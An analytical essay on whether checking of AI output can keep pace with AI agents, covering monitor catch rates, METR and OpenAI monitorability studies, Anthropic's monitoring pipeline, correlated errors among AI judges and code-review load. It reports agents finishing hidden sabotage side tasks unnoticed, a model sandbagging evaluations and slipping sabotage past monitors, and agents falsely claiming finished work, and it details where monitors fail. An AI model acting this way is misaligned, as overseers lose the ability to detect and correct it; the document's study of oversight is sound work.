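Factories sample for a different reason, to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. Dodge and Romig, at the Bell telephone company's laboratories, worked out how to do this with as little inspection as possible in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) gives the example of a batch of 1,000 parts, where the buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch with 3% defects. The inspector could test 75 parts and accept the batch only if all are good. But if 0.45% of parts are normally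 defective, 29% of batches would fail and the inspector would have to test all their remaining parts, for an average of 340 tests per batch. Testing 170 parts and allowing up to two defects gives the buyer the same protection with an average of 205 tests, because only 4% of batches fail.

The inspector checks every part in a failed batch and replaces the bad ones. As quality worsens, more batches fail and get this full inspection, which limits the average share of defective parts that leave the factory, however bad the production line gets. In one of the plans, that average can't rise above 0.5%. Dodge and Romig found that the cost of these inspections also pushed manufacturers to fix the cause of the defects. An AI company could copy the full inspections by checking all output of a given type whenever a sample of it contains too many faults.

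Most of the other conditions don't hold for AI. The factory keeps the batch until the sample passes, whereas a chatbot's replies reach the user at once and an agent's actions take effect as it works. The parts in a batch come from the same process under the same conditions, but an agent may repair a website in one run and negotiate a refund in the next. The calculations also assume that the inspector never overlooks a defect, and no AI monitor is that reliable. Even with telephone parts, Dodge and Romig didn't think sampling was suitable for properties vital to the product if inspecting every part was feasible.

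Network engineers sample far more thinly. Data travels through a network in small packets, and engineers often record only one packet in a thousand. This is enough to measure how much traffic each customer sends and to notice a flood of packets aimed at one machine. A transfer of 5,000 packets has a 99% chance of leaving at least one record, but a transfer of 10 packets has only a 1% chance, so an intruder who sends a short command will probably not appear in the sample.

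Packet sampling works because large transfers consist of many packets, and any one of them shows the sender and the destination. An agent's run also consists of many steps, but one random step may not show what the run is for, and the harm may be in a single command. Engineers can also add up packets without judging their content, while a monitor has to decide whether each output it checks is harmful, so it can make mistakes in addition to missing harm outside the sample.

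## How much is an AI check worth as the checked systems get stronger?

The share of output checked gives a check by a weak monitor the same weight as a check by a strong one. Suppose a company can afford to run a weak monitor on all its output or a strong one on 40% of it. The effective coverage (share checked times catch rate) favours the strong monitor:

| Monitor | Share checked | Catch rate | Effective coverage |
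|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 0.3 | 30% |
| Strong | 40% | 0.9 | 36% |

The strong monitor finds more harmful outputs even though it leaves 60% of the output unread. If the company could afford both monitors, the weak one would catch 30% of the harmful outputs in that unread part, which would raise the total share caught to at least 54%.

Effective coverage can also fall while the share checked stays at 100%. If agents improve and the monitor's catch rate drops from 90% to 60%, the monitor misses 40% of harmful outputs instead of 10%. If output also grows tenfold in the same period and the harmful share stays the same, the number of missed harmful outputs grows 40-fold.

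A monitor's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate, because a monitor that flags every output will also catch every bad one. Researchers therefore either compare monitors at the same false alarm rate or combine the two rates in one score.

### Stronger agents against stronger monitors

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the strength of both the agent and the monitor. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents it under the question "How might monitoring scale?". Each agent had a main task, such as looking up on Wikipedia how many people voted in an Austrian election, and a side task to finish without alerting the monitor. The six main tasks would take a person between two minutes and several hours, and the nine side tasks between ten seconds and two hours. The side tasks ranged from counting fruit in a list to installing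 software with a known security hole.

The monitor read the main task and the transcript, but not the side task's instructions. It estimated the probability that the agent was doing something other than its assigned work. METR set the flagging threshold so that each monitor flagged 5% of the runs in which an agent did only its main task.

METR measured model strength by *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more side tasks, and agents with longer time horizons completed more of them unnoticed. When the monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often the agent finished its side task unnoticed.

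Weak monitors sometimes missed the side task altogether. GPT-4 Turbo gave a probability of zero to a run in which the agent downloaded and ran a tool that searches a computer for security weaknesses. GPT-4o noticed the same tool but decided it might be part of the main task. METR found it relatively common for a monitor to fail this way, describing the odd behaviour correctly but not rating it suspicious enough to flag.

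Showing the monitor the agent's reasoning helped a great deal with one agent and little with the other:

| Agent | Average catch rate, reasoning hidden | Average catch rate, reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

METR has corrected these figures twice, and its original summary put the gain for GPT-5 at over 50 percentage points instead of 28. METR had only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, which may explain Sonnet's smaller gain, but monitors also caught Sonnet more often to begin with. The averages include weak, old monitors. GPT-5, used as a monitor, caught nearly every successful run on the side tasks that took many visible steps. It failed mostly when the agent could do the side task in its reasoning and only had to write down a short answer.

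The results could overstate how well monitors perform, because nobody had trained the agents to hide side tasks and most of them acted very suspiciously. They could also understate it, because METR hadn't tuned the monitors' instructions and counted transcripts too long for a monitor to read as ones the monitor passed. This happened in 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The 5% false alarm rate is also far higher than a large company could accept. At that rate, the 50 to 100 million transcripts that Anthropic's agents seem to produce each week would yield 2.5 to 5 million false alarms, while the company reports about 100,000 flags. A stricter threshold would reduce the catch rates, but METR doesn't report by how much.

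### How much the agent's reasoning helps

OpenAI researchers studied the value of an agent's reasoning more broadly in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They define *monitorability* as how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated. Monitorability depends on the monitor's ability and on how much information the agent's reasoning and actions contain.

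The researchers built 13 evaluations of three types. The first type changed one detail of a question, such as adding a patient's own guess at the diagnosis, and tested whether the monitor could tell that the detail had influenced the answer. The second type used mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution, and the monitor had to find evidence of one of these routes. The third type used tasks in which the researchers could establish misbehaviour independently. For example, an agent that passed the tests on an impossible coding task must have cheated.

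The researchers scored monitors by

score = catch rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10% of other cases scores 0.81. One that flags half of everything at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Unlike some common measures of accuracy, this score doesn't change when misbehaviour becomes rarer, so it can be used to compare agents that misbehave at different rates.

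With GPT-5 as the monitor, agents that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The monitor did much better when given only the reasoning than when given only the agent's actions and final answers, and it did best when given everything. Its scores were generally low when the reasoning was short or missing. A company that hides or shortens its agents' reasoning to save money therefore makes each check less valuable.

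Long reasoning doesn't help reveal every kind of misbehaviour. In one set of tasks, the tools the agents needed were broken, and some agents falsely claimed to have finished the work. Such a claim takes no planning, so the reasoning may contain no sign of it.

OpenAI's research summary *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also reports that larger monitors generally did better. Letting a monitor think for longer improved its results faster when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions than when it could read only the actions.

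The researchers could also get more evidence from an agent after it had finished by asking it, for example, whether it had done anything "sketchy". The agent's reasoning about this question helped the monitor considerably, but its answer alone helped much less. A company could reserve such questions for suspicious runs, as in staged checking.

Training could make a model's reasoning less useful to monitors, because reinforcement learning rewards results and may teach the model to shorten its reasoning or write it in a form people can't follow. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Scores rose early and then mostly held steady, except for a notable drop in the middle of the Codex run. When the researchers deliberately rewarded a smaller model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, the score fell sharply. OpenAI concluded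 that ordinary training at its current scale did little harm to monitorability, but warned that it had studied only two runs and that larger ones might be different.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reached a similarly hopeful result with a simpler method. A model graded the reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on both. The paper recommends the method for tracking a model's normal behaviour, but says it can't replace tests of models that try to mislead a monitor.

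In September 2026, less than nine months after its hopeful results, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being noticed, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

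The model's system card, a safety document released with it, calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card also reports lower monitorability across most output lengths, so the decline isn't just a result of Astra writing less.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that take little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But the number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If the catch rate had halved, flags would have halved with no improvement in behaviour. OpenAI's other tests point to a real improvement,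 so a lower catch rate probably isn't the whole explanation, but a drop in flags is less reassuring when monitorability is also falling.

### How often Anthropic's monitors catch harm

Anthropic has published catch rates for the monitors it uses on its own agents, in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It tested two versions of the monitor that reads the prompt as well as the agent's output. One version gave its verdict at once and the other reasoned first:

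| Test | Verdict at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Side tasks from SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests, by an agent without extended thinking | 89% | 94% |
| 69 runs in which Mythos Preview completed a side objective on a Linux system | 70% | 93% |
| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 90% | 87% |
| The same hard cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless activity | 68% | 63% |
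| Ordinary internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

Having the monitor reason before giving its verdict helped most on the runs by Mythos Preview itself, where it cut the misses from 30% to 7%. The monitor also flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic, so some of the gain may come from flagging more overall. Agents are also working for longer at a stretch. A monitor that catches 87% of cases in short transcripts and 63% in long ones will catch a smaller share of harm as runs lengthen, even if the agents get no better at hiding it.

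Anthropic's other monitor, which reads only what the agent writes, flagged 96% of a set of SHADE-Arena runs the company had chosen for their stealth. It flagged 72% of single pieces of reasoning in which a model played a misaligned character. In some of the pieces it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

Several of Anthropic's tests were very small. The monitor caught all five transcripts from an internal exercise, but a monitor with a true catch rate of 55% would do that about one time in twenty. A high average catch rate can also hide a severe weakness. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring found one strategy that the monitor almost never caught.

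A transcript that the first monitor flags may also never reach a researcher, because a second stage discards 95% of flags. Anthropic planted the five transcripts in a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four of them. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline, probably because the second stage focuses on the most serious kinds of risk.

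The chance that a harmful action reaches a person for review is therefore the share of activity the monitor reads, times the share of harm it catches there, times the share of those catches the second stage passes on. Anthropic's monitor reads about half the tokens from its agent scaffolds. If it catches 90% of the harm it reads and the second stage passes on 80% of that, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 36%. In traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%, the monitor would read about 5% of a run of 50 actions, and the chance is about 3.5%. A perfect monitor would barely raise the chance in that traffic, while reading everything would raise it to 72%.

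Anthropic similarly compares its gaps in coverage to "a fixed reduction in classifier recall", where *recall* means the catch rate. The comparison holds only if agents can't tell which of their runs go unread, and Anthropic considers it unlikely that Mythos Preview would exploit the gaps competently.

It also argues that monitoring can work with a modest catch rate because a model that attempted sabotage once would probably do so again. If the model decided separately on each of many occasions whether to act, its chance of acting exactly once would be at most about 37%. A monitor with a 36% chance of catching each attempt would have a 59% chance of catching at least one of two, but only if its misses are independent.

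### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Adding a second checker seems an obvious way to make up for a weak one. If two checkers each miss 20% of harmful outputs, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same cases, both miss 20% and the second adds nothing. Between these extremes, when each checker misses a fraction *q*,

fraction missed by both = *q*² + *φ* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

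where *φ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

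Choosing a second checker from another company helped surprisingly little. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. On Helm, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 14 percentage points more often than two average models. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

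Errors that an AI checker shares with the model it checks bias its verdicts in a predictable way. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers that it didn't know.

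*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the paper counted only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. It sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Models' mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate bands.

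They also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Meta model 67%, although the Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Meta model scored 51%.

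Newer research suggests that the problem persists in panels of current models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

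which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many judges of this kind a company adds, it can't get beyond 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member (71.8%), whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

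*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes the dependence between AI judges partly to shared training data and model families. If so, unanimous verdicts are less trustworthy than they seem. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges agreed on about a third of the items and were wrong on 9% of those.

These studies make a second monitor look less useful than it is, because they mostly test majority votes. A company looking for harm can instead investigate whenever any monitor raises a flag. In the Colombian test, at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, two monitors that each miss 20% of cases would both miss about 10%, so adding the second would halve the misses, while adding an independent one would cut them to a fifth. Investigating every flag also means more false alarms, since each monitor adds its own. It can't catch cases that every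 monitor misses, and all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong together on 5% of items, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 if their errors had been independent.

It is uncertain how far these figures apply to agents. The studies used exam questions and short pairs of sentences, and people often disagree about the right answer on Kohli's items. Noticing that an agent has deleted a database takes less knowledge than answering a question about tax law. Shared errors are therefore probably a more serious problem for ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong figure that a similar model would also accept, than for conspicuous actions.

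### Do monitors improve as fast as agents?

One reply to these worries is that monitors are AI models too, and improve along with the agents they watch. METR's experiment partly supports this. If the catch rate depends on the ratio between the monitor's and the agent's time horizons, and both horizons double at the same pace, the catch rate stays constant.

The reply assumes that companies keep upgrading their monitors. If time horizons double every *D* months and the monitor is *L* months behind the agent, then

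agent's time horizon / monitor's time horizon = 2^(*L*/*D*)

If time horizons double every four months, an agent has twice the time horizon of a monitor that is four months behind and eight times that of a monitor that is a year behind. The ratio stays constant as long as the lag does. But if a company keeps an old monitor because it is cheap, the ratio doubles every four months.

Progress also comes in jumps. In April 2026, Anthropic used monitors built on Claude Opus 4.6 to watch the more capable Mythos Preview, and said the difference in ability between the two was larger than between earlier releases. A company can use its newest model as the monitor from the start, but then the monitor and the agent are the same model and probably share the most errors.

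A model could also be lenient with copies of itself. Anthropic looked for this in a few small tests and found no sign of it, though the scenarios were probably not very realistic. Its researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from settings where Claude models acted as monitors or graders, and found few important misses by the models. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts without relying on the models' scores.

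The evidence on Astra is harder to reconcile with the reply. A better monitor can draw more from the same reasoning, but it can't recover information that the agent never wrote down. If OpenAI scored Astra and Sol with the same monitor, as it did for different agents in its 2025 research, the comparison leaves out the benefit of newer monitors and may overstate the loss. Even so, Astra suggests that improving the agent can by itself lower the value of a check.

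On this evidence, the reply is strongest for harm that takes many visible steps, where METR's best monitor missed very little. It is weaker for harm an agent can do in one short action after reasoning that is hidden from the monitor or can't be trusted, and for errors the monitor itself would make. A single catch rate averages over these cases, so it can hold steady while the monitor gets worse at catching one kind of harm and better at catching another.

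Companies can only find out how well a monitor works by measuring its catch rate again for each new pair of agent and monitor. This requires harmful cases that somebody has identified by other means. To establish with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of a given kind of harm, a company needs 29 such cases, and the monitor has to catch every one. OpenAI expects such cases to become scarcer in tests as models behave better.

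Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that an AI judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of independently verified answers an evaluation needs.

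## Must checking by people fall behind?

Testing a monitor requires independently verified answers. For most AI output, those answers still come from people, and the number of qualified people doesn't double every few months. The consequences are clearest in software, because companies record both code changes and the reviews of those changes.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

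Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which colleagues read and comment on before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with AI tools, which staff could use without limit. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

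The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The table applies He and colleagues' percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025, on the assumption that the percentages and the growth in volume start from the same period.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
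| All | 100 | 310 | 3.1× |
| With at least one human review | 89 | 211 | 2.4× |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 | 1.7× |
| With silent human approval only | about 50 | about 150 | 3× |
| Without human review | 11 | 99 | 9× |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 | 14× |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Much of the extra reviewing was also light. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comment per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviews with comments therefore grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, which suggests that each person can do only a fairly fixed amount of careful reading.

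Reviews of AI-written code also took longer. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. Labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. The label may partly mark harder work, so the delay may not come from AI. The 20% figure may also be too low, because towards the end the company began to let AI tools approve some changes, which shortened the wait for many of them.

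The usual signs of trouble didn't appear. The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as *reverts*, fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held up, because a revert needs somebody to notice the fault:

revert rate = fault rate × chance that someone notices the fault and undoes the change

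The revert rate stays at 1% if the fault rate doubles from 2% to 4% while the chance of a revert halves from 50% to 25%. A fall in careful reading could have this effect. Developers can also repair a fault without undoing the change that caused it. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, which is mildly reassuring. But none of these measures would detect a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to change in two years. The merge rate is even less informative, since AI tools now do much of the review that used to decide what merged.

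The company wanted AI use to succeed and paid for as much of it as staff wanted, so other companies may see smaller effects. Wider data show a similar but smaller decline in reading. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell for all types of pull request, including those without traceable AI use. The review rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for the rest, but the difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the researchers' term for contributors who run many agents at once, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about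 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone but their author. Contributors who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted pull requests merged faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. When people worked without AI, core members were the ones whose pull requests were merged faster and with less scrutiny.

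More code doesn't always mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity*. At 180%, developers do more than twice as much coding per release as before. Review, testing and decisions about what to ship may be holding releases back, or much of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. The two totals alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

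### The work that alerts create

The company that He and colleagues studied kept up by giving much of its reviewing to AI tools. Automated checks make work for people too, because somebody has to decide what to do about the flags. The number of reviewers a monitor needs is

reviewers = outputs per week × share flagged × hours per flag / hours each person works per week

Suppose agents produce 10 million transcripts a week and the monitor's false alarm rate is 0.1%. The monitor then raises 10,000 false alarms a week. If a person needs 20 minutes to dismiss each one, dismissing them all takes about 3,300 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 83 people.

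Real cases would be hard to find among the alerts. If one transcript in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of those, it flags 80 harmful transcripts a week. Each reviewer then works through about 120 alerts a week, of which one is real. A person who dismisses 119 alerts for every real one will probably start to dismiss them faster, and the system's catch rate then depends on how attentive that person stays.

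A false alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic. Anthropic's monitor flagged between 0.3% and 1% of ordinary internal traffic, depending on the version. At those rates, reading the flagged transcripts among the same 10 million would take 250 to 830 people. The company's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts each week, and reading those would also take about 830 people.

If output grows 4.6-fold a year, as traffic through Google's model APIs did, the company would need about 380 people instead of 83 after one year and about 1,760 after two. To keep the number at 83, it would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.02% in the first year and 0.005% in the second. With the same monitor, a lower false alarm rate usually means a lower catch rate, so the company would need a better monitor every year to avoid adding staff.

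A second AI stage can reduce the load. If it discards 95% of alerts, as Anthropic's does, about four people could handle the rest. AI summaries can also shorten each review. But both methods let models decide what people see, so the quality of what people review depends on how well the models choose. Anthropic's second stage, for example, dropped two real incidents that its first stage had flagged.

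### A model in which the gap has to widen

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this imbalance will shape the whole economy. Their model treats work as a range of tasks, numbered *i* from 0 to 1, and compares two costs for each task. The *cost to automate* is what it costs to have an AI agent do the task:

*c*ₐ(*i*) = *H*(*i*) / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))

*H*(*i*) measures how complicated the task is, meaning how many variables affect the right answer. *K* is the stock of computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is companies' private knowledge. An increase in any of these three makes every task cheaper to automate.

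The *cost to verify* is what it costs for a person to check the result:

*c*ₕ(*i*) = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is the checker's experience, and *t*(*i*) is the time until the truth about the result is known. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. The waiting time counts even if the checker does nothing, because the checker is responsible for the result until the truth is known. Experience shortens the wait, since an expert can often foresee how something will turn out.

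But experience also raises wages. If a checker with twice the experience needs half the time but earns three times as much, each check costs 1.5 times as much as before. Catalini and colleagues call this a potential "verification cost disease".

Two thresholds turn these costs into shares of all tasks. A company automates a task if the agent costs less than the wage *w*, and it can afford to check a task if the check costs less than *B*, the most it would pay to be safe:

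*m*ₐ = ∫₀¹ 1[*c*ₐ(*i*) < *w*] d*i*

*m*ₕ = ∫₀¹ 1[*c*ₕ(*i*) < *B*] d*i*

The expression in square brackets counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, so *m*ₐ is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and *m*ₕ is the share that people can afford to check. The *measurability gap* is the difference, Δ*m* = *m*ₐ − *m*ₕ. The *verifiable share*, *s*ᵥ, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. Together the conditions divide all work into four zones:

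| | People can afford to check it | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Too expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the model, only agent work in the safe industrial zone counts as productive. Agent work outside it uses up resources and adds to hidden risk. Total capacity for measurable work is therefore the human hours spent on it plus *s*ᵥ × *L*, where *L* is all the agent labour available and *s*ᵥ is the share of it in the safe industrial zone.

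The gap widens because computing power and knowledge appear only in the cost to automate. As they grow, *c*ₐ falls for every task and *m*ₐ rises. Wages, experience and the wait for results decide the cost to verify, and none of them improves with more chips, so *m*ₕ stays where it is. An example with four tasks and invented prices shows the effect. A person would cost $100 for any of the tasks, and the company would pay up to $50 to check one:

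| Task | Agent's cost today | With 10 times the computing | With 100 times | Cost to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a failing test | $20 | $2 | $0.20 | $5 |
| Summarise a contract | $60 | $6 | $0.60 | $40 |
| Redesign a database | $400 | $40 | $4 | $200 |
| Plan a company's investments | $5,000 | $500 | $50 | $3,000 |
| Share automated | 50% | 75% | 100% | |
| Share people can afford to check | 50% | 50% | 50% | |
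| Measurability gap | 0 | 25 points | 50 points | |

Although the verifiable share is 50% in all three cases, people could check all of the agents' work at the start but only half at the end.

Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to get worse. Junior staff build experience by doing routine work, and if agents take over that work, fewer people will become expert checkers. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that the researchers cite a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. Meanwhile, senior staff turn their knowledge into training data for systems that may replace them. Both trends would lower *S* over time, which would raise the cost of each check. The employment figure is only an early sign, because a shortage of junior staff takes years to become a shortage of experts.

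The measurability gap is a poor measure of danger, even within the model. Because *m*ₐ covers the safe and runaway zones and *m*ₕ covers the safe and artisan zones, the gap equals the size of the runaway zone minus the size of the artisan zone. If 20% of tasks are in the runaway zone and 30% are in the artisan zone, the gap is minus 10 points, even though a fifth of tasks are automated and too expensive to check. The gap also widens harmlessly when a task that people can easily check becomes cheap to automate. The size of the runaway zone, *m*ₐ − *s*ᵥ, would be a better warning sign.

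The definitions also treat a task as verifiable if a single check is affordable, however many copies of the task agents perform. The model does limit human time elsewhere, by treating people's unmeasured work as a separate, scarce input to production. But volume was the main problem at the company that He and colleagues studied. Its engineers had time to read any particular pull request, but not 3.1 times as many.

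### Why companies might deploy unchecked agents anyway

Catalini and colleagues claim that unverified deployment becomes "privately rational", meaning that it benefits the company even when it leaves society as a whole worse off. Suppose a task costs $100 with a person and $5 with an agent, and checking the agent's work costs $200. A checked agent costs $205, so no company would choose it. Suppose also that one unchecked run in 100 does $50,000 of harm, an average of $500 per run, and that a person wouldn't make this mistake. If the company paid for all the harm, an unchecked agent would cost it $505, so it would use a person. If it paid for only a tenth, and customers or the public bore the rest, the agent would cost it $55. The company would save $45 per task, and others would lose an average of $450.

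The researchers call this harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the faulty work looks useful when it arrives. They expect competition to push companies towards it. The argument depends on who bears the harm as well as on what checks cost. It is strongest where harm is slow to appear and hard to trace, and weaker where a company bears most of the harm itself, as when an agent deletes the company's own database.

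The claim that unverified work contributes nothing is too strong. About a third of the pull requests in the final month of He and colleagues' data had no human review, and most of those were not reverted, which is a crude sign that they worked. Unchecked output may well have positive value on average. The model is more convincing about rare, severe failures, which don't show up in an average until one happens.

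Companies can also have AI check AI, which the researchers call a "tempting shortcut" that produces false confidence. They argue that models share blind spots, as the overlap between different models' wrong answers suggests. If 10% of an agent's outputs are faulty, a checker that catches 80% of faults would leave faults in about 2% of the outputs it passes. If the checker shares many of the agent's blind spots and catches only 40%, the figure is about 6%. The company sees a passing mark either way, so it may rely on output with nearly three times as many faults as it expects.

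The AI checker that removes 40% of faults is still useful. An AI check becomes dangerous when it replaces a better check or leads a company to take bigger risks. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI review replaced part of the human review, but nobody measured how many faults either caught.

The model's central assumption, that computing power can't lower the cost of verification, is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count steering and verification as human work only while nobody can measure them. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a test that a piece of code either passes or fails, they reclassify it as execution, which machines can do. What they still call verification is therefore limited by human time. They don't treat it as inevitable that checking will fall behind, and they call for better tools and training so that human checking can grow. How much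 checking machines can take over, and how quickly, is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case of machines taking over such checking. Mathematicians have traditionally accepted a proof after enough specialists have read it, which can take years. A mathematician or an AI model can now write a theorem and its proof as code in a programming language called *Lean*. A program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms and the steps before it. Writing a proof in this form is called *formalising* it.

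Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one written in Lean only requires applying exact rules. Lean can therefore check a proof that hardly any mathematician could have found. Unless Lean itself has a bug, it rejects every step that doesn't follow, however capable the model that wrote the proof. The catch rate of AI monitors, by contrast, falls somewhat as the agents they watch improve.

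It also takes fairly little time. In September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an AI-generated answer to a question about whether the smooth flow of a fluid can break down, with a Lean proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The second stage therefore took about 19% as long as the first, although the two may have used different amounts of computing. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that, for two results OpenAI announced in October, formalisation came the day after the proof.

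Computing power has cut the time it takes to learn whether a long proof is correct from years to hours. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, the cost to verify did fall here with more chips. They could reply that this check has become execution and that people still have to do the rest, which is in fact considerable.

### What mathematicians still have to judge

Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. For example, it would accept a proof of any claim about all even primes greater than ten, because there are none. A slightly wrong definition, or one extra condition that makes the problem easy, can also lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. A person who knows the subject has to read the statement and its definitions, and check which axioms the proof uses.

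Checking the translation into Lean takes much less reading than checking the whole proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, describes an August release of ten results whose files list the exact name and axioms of twelve main statements. Anyone who wants to check the translation can read those twelve statements instead of the papers' 249 pages, and Lean has to check the rest.

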